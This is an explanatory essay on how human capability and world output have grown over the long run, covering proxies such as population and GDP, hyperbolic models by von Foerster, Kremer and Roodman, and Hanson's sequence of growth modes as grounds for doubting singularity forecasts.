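# How Human Capability Grows over the Long Run, and the Case against Exponential Technology Forecasts

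## What is growing, how it is measured, and the shapes growth can take

Human capability is what a society can do with its knowledge, tools, people and organisation. It has grown enormously since the end of the last Ice Age, and for most of that time its growth has sped up. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) uses world population figures of about 4 million for 10,000 BCE, 170 million for the year 1 and 6 billion for around 2000. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings surely took millennia (Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

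Economists, historians and computer scientists explain this record differently and draw very different forecasts from it. Some expect growth to keep speeding up until machine intelligence changes life in ways no one can predict, an event they call the technological singularity. Others expect steady growth or a levelling off. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people measure different things or use one word for several different curves.

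### What stands in for capability

Nobody can observe capability directly, so every account relies on a proxy. The oldest is population. It works for most of history because, as the English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, population presses against the food supply. A better plough fed people well for a while, but families grew until the extra people had used up the gain. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the outcome as a larger population but not a significantly richer one. If technology limits population, then population indicates the level of technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) used this reasoning to test a theory of growth with population figures going back a million years. The proxy stopped working once people grew richer and had fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent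 a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, though few would say that the growth of human know-how slowed by half over the same years.

Gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, reflects rising living standards as well as rising population. Roodman prefers it as the better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. For dates before 1820, though, it is mostly a population estimate multiplied by a guess at income per person. De Long found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he extrapolated that relation back to estimate incomes in antiquity. Population and gross world product are therefore not independent measures of growth in the distant past.

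Gross product also accounts poorly for new kinds of goods. De Long estimates that about three quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and standard methods do not count the benefit of this wider choice. He therefore multiplies measured growth since 1800 by four, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. With this adjustment, average income rose about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with eight- to ninefold without it.

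To isolate the effect of technology, economists use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory makes 10 percent more with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 10 percent. Statisticians add up the inputs they can count and attribute the remaining growth in output to productivity, so the figure includes better management and measurement error as well as inventions. Calculating it also requires good records of capital and labour, which don't exist for most of history. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) therefore uses output per person in France as a proxy for long-run productivity at the economic frontier.

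A single technology is far easier to measure, and the numbers are far more dramatic. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, according to Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. But one technology is a poor guide to overall growth. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones compare Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Arithmetic speed increased by a factor of roughly a hundred billion between the two, but economic growth did not accelerate.

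The last kind of proxy is a composite index. The best known is by the Stanford historian Ian Morris, who devised it to compare East and West over 16,000 years. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings "to get things done", which is close to capability as defined above. Morris scores it on four traits: energy captured per person, size of the largest city, capacity to make war, and information technology. The society with the highest value on a trait in the year 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion. Morris estimates energy capture in the leading Western region at 4,000 kilocalories per person per day in 14,000 BCE, 31,000 at the height of Rome, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000.

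The index measures growth that food and wages do not show. Morris's energy series rises more than ninefold by 1800, with most of the increase in fuel, buildings and goods, so a historian who looks only at what ordinary people ate may conclude that little happened before then. Morris estimates the margin of error at perhaps 10 percent and under 20, too little to change the overall pattern.

The weighting is harder to defend. Morris gives the traits equal points in 2000 because there is no obvious reason to favour one, but this makes their weights very unequal in earlier periods. For most of its span, the index largely measures energy. The information technology score rose eightyfold during the twentieth century, so it contributed about 3 points in 1900, while energy contributed 100.

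### Four shapes of growth

Whichever proxy is used, its growth can take different shapes. The table shows four quantities that all start at 100 and initially grow by 3 percent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 500.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 160 | 220 | 280 | 400 |
| Exponential | 100 | 182 | 332 | 605 | 2,009 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 204 | 625 | 10,000 | none: infinite by year 67 |
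| Logistic (S-curve) | 100 | 173 | 264 | 352 | 457 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 3, so its percentage rate keeps falling and is below 1 percent by year 100. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate fixed, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals, here about every 23 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. By year 60 the hyperbolic curve is growing at 30 percent a year, the rate at which economists start to call growth in world output explosive.

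Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then levels off at a limit. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, suggests why knowledge might grow this way. If the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and progress slows as the total nears the maximum. Absolute gains are largest at the halfway point, when people would feel they were living through unprecedented change.

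The column for year 20 shows the exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves at 182, 204 and 173, close enough that noisy data could easily hide the differences. By year 60, the largest value is more than 28 times the smallest. A curve that fits the early part of a process well can therefore still give a useless forecast.

### One equation and its deadline

One equation covers three of the four shapes. If y is the quantity that grows, then

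growth rate = a × y^B

where a is a constant that sets the pace and B says how strongly size affects the percentage rate. When B is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential. When B is −1, the percentage rate falls exactly as fast as y rises, and growth is linear. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic. Only the S-curve needs an extra term, for its ceiling.

Roodman traces the equation to a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who gave it a simple interpretation. Suppose two colonies of bacteria each grow by 3 percent a day. If neither affects the other, their combined population also grows by 3 percent a day. A collection grows exponentially when its parts do not interact. But people interact by competing for land, which pushes B down, and by copying one another's inventions, which pushes it up.

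A positive B brings an odd consequence: the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. The proof takes a few lines. Instead of y, follow the quantity z = 1/y^B, which shrinks as y grows. Ordinary calculus shows that z falls by the same amount, a × B, every year. Something that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on schedule, after z/(a × B) years, and when z is zero y is infinite. Since a × y^B is just today's growth rate, the time left simplifies to

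years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 3 percent growth and B = 0.5, the time is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. With B = 1, it is about 33 years. In that case each doubling takes half as long as the one before (16.7 years, then 8.3, then 4.2, and so on), so infinitely many doublings take a total of only 33.3 years.

The long-run data in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggest a B between 0.5 and 0.75. On that page's estimate, an economy growing 1 percent a year would reach infinity in about 200 years, which matches the formula for B = 0.5. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for gross world product since 10,000 BCE is 0.55. The size of B matters a good deal in practice. A B of 0.01 also leads to infinity, but at 3 percent growth it takes more than 3,000 years.

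### Three things called singularity

The date at which the formula reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate some time before then. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Sandberg describes work that accepts an equation for knowledge only if knowledge neither starts from zero nor reaches infinity at a finite date, a test that only exponential growth can pass. Sandberg finds this test too strict, because a model can fit well for a long time and still break down near the singularity, and the breakdown may be a sign of a coming change of regime.

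Claims about an economic singularity concern output. Nordhaus uses the term for a boundary beyond which improvements in computing spread through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Only Type II involves a singularity in the mathematical sense. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists both kinds of explosion alongside milder outcomes, including a slowdown in growth and a single permanent increase in the growth rate like the one the Industrial Revolution brought.

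The technological singularity is the forecast that machine intelligence will make technical change so fast that nobody can predict life beyond that point. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. He called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In a passage reproduced by Singularity Weblog, he compares the event to the centre of a black hole. The comparison is about what an observer can foresee, not about infinite output.

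Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, and complained that critics often dismiss them all as unphysical, assuming that each requires something infinite. Few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. The three senses also need not occur together. Kremer's model of population has a mathematical singularity but no intelligent machines. Superhuman machines could arrive while output grew only modestly, if production still depended on something they could not improve, such as the efficiency of power plants, which the laws of thermodynamics cap.

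### Why ideas are unlike land and machines

Economists usually explain why B should ever be above 0 by pointing out that ideas are non-rival. One person's use of an idea leaves as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer made this point central to growth theory in 1990 and later shared a Nobel prize for the work, which Jones (2019) reviews in *Paul Romer*. Calculus is non-rival, but a field, a machine or an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, since whoever uses it keeps others from using it at that moment. One of Romer's favourite examples of a non-rival idea was the recipe for oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and a few salts in the right proportions that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once somebody had found the recipe, it could be used to save any number of children.

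A computer company can double its output by building an identical factory across the street, with the same number of workers and machines. It has to double these rival inputs, but it can reuse the existing computer design. If it doubles the rival inputs and also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Jones explains that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet program could do the same for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the amount per person. Jones also notes that patents restrict the use of ideas and that societies sometimes forget them, as happened with Roman concrete.

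Non-rivalry makes a positive B possible but does not guarantee it. A larger society has more people to look for ideas and more people to benefit from each one, but each new idea may be harder to find than the last. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that the same equations can produce either steady or accelerating growth, depending largely on what happens to the extra output. In the models its author finds most plausible, the search for ideas has diminishing returns, and a population that grows at a steady percentage rate produces economic growth at a steady percentage rate. If extra output also leads to more people, who then find more ideas, growth can accelerate.

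### Where the accounts divide

Many of the disagreements in this field are about B. One is whether a single positive value describes all of history, or whether farming and industry each had a roughly constant doubling time, with abrupt jumps in between. Another is how fast ideas get harder to find, and whether the number of researchers can grow quickly enough to compensate. In rich countries, more output no longer leads to more children, which breaks the old feedback loop. Much of the argument about artificial intelligence is about whether machines that do research could restore it.

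Other disputes involve more than the value of one number. Information technology may speed up its own improvement while the rest of the economy grows slowly. Overall growth would then depend partly on how easily cheap computation can replace labour, energy and materials. Some writers locate capability in the network that connects people and their tools, rather than in individual minds or machines. Any curve that looks exponential or hyperbolic today could also be the lower half of an S-curve whose ceiling is still unknown.

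## The view that growth feeds on its own size

The strongest case for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. The theory is based on standard economics and fits population estimates for the past million years well. However, a famous forecast of hyperbolic growth, which set a date of November 2026, failed.

### The doomsday formula

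Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday* by noting that most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The result is an S-curve, which matches fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. They argued that people differ from flies because people can communicate and so form coalitions, and that a population with strong enough links behaves like a single player in a game against nature. They therefore assumed that births minus deaths, per head, would rise with the size of the population instead of falling, and used the data to estimate how steeply.

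A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, from which they dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent. The expression in brackets is the number of years left, and when it reaches zero the population is infinite. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the years left. In terms of the growth equation above, B is 1/0.99, or 1.01. Population had grown at a rate almost exactly proportional to its own size.

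The formula also does better than one might expect far outside its own data. It gives about 200,000 people for a million years ago, compared with the estimate of 125,000 that Kremer later used, though both figures are very rough. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does less well for antiquity, giving 95 million people for the year 1, just over half of Kremer's 170 million. It also dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

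2026.87 falls in the middle of November 2026, and the paper's full title named Friday the 13th. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that the three chose the date first and then fitted the rest of the formula around it, which would have been much easier when calculations were done by slide rule.

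### How the forecast held up

The formula can be checked against actual counts, in billions of people:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2023 | 47 | about 8 |

The real population was above the doomsday curve for three decades, and in 1980 it was 12 percent above. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the articles that followed the original, including "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the two curves diverged around 1993, halfway between the forecast and its deadline.

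After that the gap grew very fast. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) explains that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Even if the true deadline were mid-2032, the latest date within the margin of error, world population would now have to be growing by about 18 percent a year, compared with actual growth of about 1 percent in 2020.

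Cohen complains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a little unfair, because the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant the date as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should act before finite resources forced them to. The paper did overestimate the difficulty. It describes such a control as extraordinarily hard to set up and mentions laws and heavy taxes on large families, but according to Mapping Ignorance, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

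The forecast failed, but a formula with three fitted numbers had described two thousand years of population growth and then worked for another thirty years. That success needs explaining, and the coalition argument is too vague to explain it.

### Kremer's model, step by step

Kremer supplied the missing economic explanation in 1993 by combining Malthus's view of population with the idea that a roughly constant fraction of people are inventors.

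The model starts with production. Output depends on technology A, on the number of people p, and on land, which doesn't grow and so drops out of the equation:

output = A × p^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing total income by the population p gives income per person, A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

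Malthus provides the next step: population rises or falls until income per person is back at subsistence. In the simplest version of the model this adjustment is instant, so income always equals subsistence. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes a third as a generous estimate of land's share in production, which makes α two thirds and the exponent 3. Doubling the level of technology then supports eight times as many people. In terms of growth rates,

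growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

so a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 3 percent more people.

Then comes invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of being clever or lucky enough to invent something, however many other people there are. Twice the population makes twice the inventions, and everyone can use them all:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is the research productivity of an average person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

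growth rate of p = (g / (1 − α)) × p

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the doomsday equation with B equal to 1, and the derivation does not use the data that von Foerster and colleagues fitted.

Kremer argues that the model applies to any group of people who can learn from one another, even with a very long delay, and so to the world as a whole. This is his answer to the obvious objection that China and India had enormous populations for centuries but did not become the richest places on Earth. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), although it has far fewer people, because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

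The invention step assumes that an inventor today improves technology by the same percentage as an inventor in the Bronze Age, but ideas may get harder to find. If each invention adds only a fixed amount to A, its percentage effect shrinks as A rises, and the growth rate of A is g × p/A. With α at two thirds, A is proportional to the cube root of p, so population grows at a rate proportional to p^(2/3). B falls from 1 to two thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic. Growth can therefore stay hyperbolic even if ideas get considerably harder to find, as long as more ideas keep producing more people.

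Kremer also considers a rival explanation in which existing knowledge speeds the growth of new knowledge and population plays no part. To fit the historical record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing close to that happened.

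### A million years of population growth

If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, population would also have grown at a steady rate, and there would be no link between its size and its growth rate. Kremer tested for this link across 37 intervals between population estimates from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990, comparing the population at the start of each interval with the average growth rate over that interval.

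Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual population growth, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. For 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, the line gives a growth rate of 0.85 percent a year, and the actual rate over the following two decades was 0.83 percent. Population size accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, that share dropped to 62 percent, but the slope hardly changed. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

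Poor data is an obvious concern, but random errors work against the theory. If a historian's estimate for some year is too low, growth from that year to the next will look too fast, so a small population will seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what the model predicts. Systematic errors could be a bigger problem, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, has questioned whether the ancient figures are reliable enough for this sort of test at all.

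Kremer also worried that the result might come entirely from the Industrial Revolution. He found that growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. So growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, though very unevenly. The Black Death cut Europe's population by a third, and wars and conquests in China did comparable damage. When the test counts every interval equally, the link loses statistical significance for several stretches between the decline of Rome and 1500.

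### Regions cut off by the sea

The second test, which does not need a long series of estimates, compares regions that were cut off from each other. Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted, the sea rose, and the land bridges between several parts of the world disappeared. People on either side had started with similar tools, but they could not copy from each other again until Columbus. Larger regions had more people from the beginning, so on Kremer's theory they should have made more inventions and ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

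| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither weapon, and archaeological finds suggest they had once made bone tools and then lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has only about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size had no effect, the chance of the five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

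Britain is a milder case. It lost its land bridge around 5500 BCE and fell behind the Continent. Farming arrived with immigrants about 1,500 years later, and metalworking only around 2300 BCE.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with a theory in which population size doesn't matter. But it consists of only five cases, and the regions also differ in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also fits the ranking of the regions better than their actual densities. To match the Old World's density, Kremer has to assume that population affects growth more than six times as strongly as in the time-series test. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the true figure. Kremer mentions differences in land quality and errors in the early estimates as possible reasons, and allows that the simple model may be at fault.

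### Roodman's simulated histories

Kremer's regression treats chance as an error to tack on at the end of each interval. In a system that feeds on its own size, chance does more than that. A run of good harvests leaves more people alive, who have more ideas, so one piece of luck affects everything that follows. Roodman built a model in 2020 to take account of this, borrowing the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. Stated informally, its equation is

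growth rate = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is gross world product, s sets the pace, and δ stands for steady gains or losses that don't depend on size, such as wear and tear. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one alters the y on which later growth depends.

The data start in 10,000 BCE with a world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. After fitting the model, Roodman used it to generate thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output had exploded by 3000 BCE, and in some others it still hadn't by the year 5000. The real world stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a very good fit for a single equation covering twelve thousand years.

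An explosion to infinity remained almost certain after Roodman added chance to his model, though he had hoped the change would make it merely possible. For histories that begin in 10,000 BCE, the median date of explosion is 1527. For those that begin in 2019, it is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability of no explosion ever is about 1 in 10^69.

A probability like that is very weak evidence about the actual future, because it assumes that the equation is correct. With B at 0.55 and a large starting economy, an economy that follows the equation is almost certain to reach infinite size. As Roodman notes, the calculation allows for random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

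Roodman tested for that separately. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then did the same for other dates, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the actual values should have been spread evenly across the percentiles. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though each new test included the previous high value in its data. If the model were correct, any given three values in a row would all be that high about once in a thousand times. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

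Recent growth has fallen well short of the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047. That curve passes through $500 trillion in 2037. To get there from the 2019 figure, world output would have to grow by an average of 11 percent a year. It grew by less than 4 percent a year as it doubled between 2000 and 2019.

### Why the theory survives a bad forecast

Roodman keeps the approach despite two such failures because, he argues, acceleration follows naturally from ordinary economics, while steady growth has to be added as a separate assumption.

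He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double the first three, which doubles output. They also double technology, which doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so all four inputs rise by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. It has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

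Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s rules out explosive growth, in which output passes any limit within a finite time, by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how much a society invests in it. But rich societies spend more on research than poor ones. When Roodman lets output affect technology and every other input, steady growth essentially never occurs, and small differences at the start have enormous consequences. Two of his simulated economies began with 0.03117 and 0.03107 units of capital, skills and technology. The first exploded around 1800, while the second sank into permanent poverty.

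On this view, the puzzle is why growth has been so steady for the last two centuries. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though the country's population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7 percent over the same period. Roodman knows of no explanation for this steadiness as simple as the one for acceleration, so he cannot rule out that it is a pause of a century or two in the acceleration.

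That is a fair point about theory, but it doesn't make 2047 a good forecast. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability, which could lead to explosive growth or collapse. New ideas take time to spread, so even a real explosion would produce very large but finite numbers. When Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that the economy uses up, the boom arrives a thousand years sooner and then turns into a collapse.

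### The link that broke

Kremer's model can explain its own failure if we drop the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Technology can in principle improve at any speed, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. With α at two thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. World population growth never exceeded 2.1 percent a year, so once technology improved by more than about 0.7 percent a year, population could not keep up and income per person began to rise.

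At low incomes, a rise in income meant more food and more surviving children, but at higher incomes people had fewer children, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer suggests that likely causes include rising wages, which make parents' time more valuable, especially for women, and the spread of education. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman adopts, emphasises that new technology made schooling more worthwhile, so parents put their resources into educating a few children instead of supporting many. The average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two thirds of the world's people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the number needed to keep a population stable.

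Kremer's own figures show the effect on the loop. His fitted line implies that the 1980s population of 4.45 billion should have grown by 2.3 percent a year. The actual rate was 1.8 percent and falling. Earlier shortfalls had come from plagues and wars, after which the old pattern returned. This shortfall came from prosperity, so there is no reason to expect it to correct itself as people get richer.

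More output, then, no longer leads to more people, although more people presumably still produce more ideas. This need not make any particular country poorer. Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reports on new research by Scott and other economists finding that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. That result is consistent with Kremer's theory, because a country with few children can still use inventions from elsewhere, as Belgium does. The theory is about the total number of people in the world who are looking for ideas, and a birth rate that falls nearly everywhere affects that number in a way that no single country can offset by borrowing inventions.

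### What would restore it

For growth to feed on its own size again, extra output would have to increase research proportionally and without limit. Larger families would do this. Kremer's model implies that faster population growth speeds up technology in the long run, though he warns that paying people to have children might slow it at first by lowering incomes and therefore research productivity. But birth rates are falling, and a child born today will not be doing research until the middle of the century.

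Societies can also move people from other work into research. This helps only while the share of researchers keeps rising, which it cannot do forever.

In Roodman's version of the theory, output buys new technology directly, so growth can keep accelerating even if the population stands still. But growth since 1990 has fallen short of the model's predictions, even though world output kept rising and there was more to spend on research than ever before. The most likely reason is that research budgets mostly pay for the time of trained people, and a bigger budget does not quickly create more of them. Machines that could do the research would remove that limit, since it takes months to build a computer and about twenty-five years to raise and train a scientist.

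## The view that history is a series of separate growth regimes

The hyperbolic account treats the farming and industrial revolutions as parts of one accelerating curve, which makes the steady growth of the last two centuries hard to explain. In the rival account, steady growth is normal. The economy doubles at regular intervals within an era, and on rare occasions it switches to a much shorter interval. The economist Robin Hanson quantified this idea and used the numbers to make a forecast. Other economists have tried to explain why such a switch would happen, in work called unified growth theory.

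### Three exponentials joined together

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of growth modes to world output since 2 million BCE, using De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE onwards. A growth mode is a long period with its own roughly constant doubling time. The simplest way to combine modes is to add them, like savings accounts with different interest rates. A small account with a high rate hardly affects the total at first, but it eventually outgrows the others, and the total then grows at that account's rate.

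A plain sum fits the data well but needs four modes, including one that doubled every 58 years, dominated from 1730 to 1903 and corresponds to no obvious kind of economy. It seems to be there only because the passage from farming to industry was slower than a sum allows. Hanson therefore preferred a more flexible formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new mode, and a controls how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, output equals the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. The growth rate of output is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. A small a brings those weights closer together, so a new mode affects growth while it is still tiny, and the transition takes a long time.

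Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, because a reflects how easily one thing can replace another. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry he estimates it at 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farming. With these values, the new mode's share of the weighting rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years for farming (fewer than three of its doubling times) and about 430 years for industry (68 of its doubling times).

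| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Number of doublings | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

The first row measures the growth of animal brains, which Hanson includes as a stand-in for whatever came before human economies. The date of 2020 for industry looks odd. It means that the world economy of 2000, which Hanson took to be doubling about every 15 years, was still only partway to its full industrial speed of doubling every 6.3 years, or growing nearly 12 percent a year.

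### The next mode in the series

If another switch resembles the earlier ones, it should speed up growth by a similar factor. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 9 to 16 days. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, reproduces a popular essay in which Hanson widens the range to 7–16 days and expects the new mode within about seventy years. The seven-day figure assumes a speed-up of about 300, which Hanson gets by comparing the growth of animal brains with the expansion of the universe.

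The predicted date of the next growth mode depends on how many doublings industry lasts. Hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming about seven and a half. Industry had already passed nine by 2004, so by their standard the next mode was overdue. The original paper puts the two implied dates at 1976 and 1996. Hanson's estimate of seventy years is based instead on the growth of brains, which lasted sixteen doublings. If industry also lasts sixteen, it had about seven left, at roughly a decade each.

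Hanson illustrated a switch with a hypothetical one as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. World output grows by 6 percent in 2040, and the change in 2041 is no bigger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation. Growth then rises noticeably to 8 percent in 2042, followed by 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046.

Hanson suggests that the cause could be a machine that can do nearly everything people do. Wages take about 70 percent of world income, so replacing labour would matter far more than cheaper energy or land. Finney asked how this fits with Hanson's earlier doubts. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that explosive growth requires a technology that raises the return even on the worst investment anyone still makes. Almost free electricity would not do it, since consumers pay mostly for delivery. Hanson concluded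 that no single technology was likely to do it quickly. Replacing human labour is at least a better candidate than cheap electricity, because almost every kind of production needs labour.

### How much the pattern can support

Human history contains only two of these transitions, and the third in the table is from animal evolution to hunting. The evidence for the hunting mode is thin. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had only two population estimates, about ten thousand people 2 million years ago and about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Using genetic evidence, the researchers who supplied them could not reject steady exponential growth over the whole period, which is much weaker than showing that it occurred. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that better evidence about the forager era could test the theory,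 since human capacity should have grown fairly smoothly throughout that era if the theory is right.

The forecast also varies widely with the choice of model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, first gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The sum of four modes gives anything from 18 days to four years. Only the CES version gives the narrow range of about two weeks, by starting from a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never reached. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, describes past jumps of 60- to 250-fold and an economy that doubles every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months, but the article forecasts a "week to a month".

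Hanson checked the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of four modes then forecasts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's figures. The CES version, which Hanson prefers, forecasts only a 22-fold rise because it puts the arrival of full industrial growth in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates.

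The CES version also fails for the years since 2000, but in the opposite direction. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, whereas measured output doubled. De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about one doubling a century, raises the measured increase only to about 2.3-fold. The CES version also implies that the growth rate should have been climbing towards 12 percent a year, but it has not climbed that way.

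More fundamentally, the formula does not explain why growth jumps. If the industrial mode is projected backwards from 2020, it would have been less than a trillionth the size of the old one in 1750, so it cannot be a real group of factories and workshops. Roodman notes that, taken literally, the model implies that our ape-like ancestors already had the growth processes behind every later revolution, each too small to notice. Hanson suggests instead that a new mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size or density. He also notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, while world output did not grow that fast until much later. The industrial mode may therefore be a network of specialists who share knowledge, though he calls the evidence for this weak.

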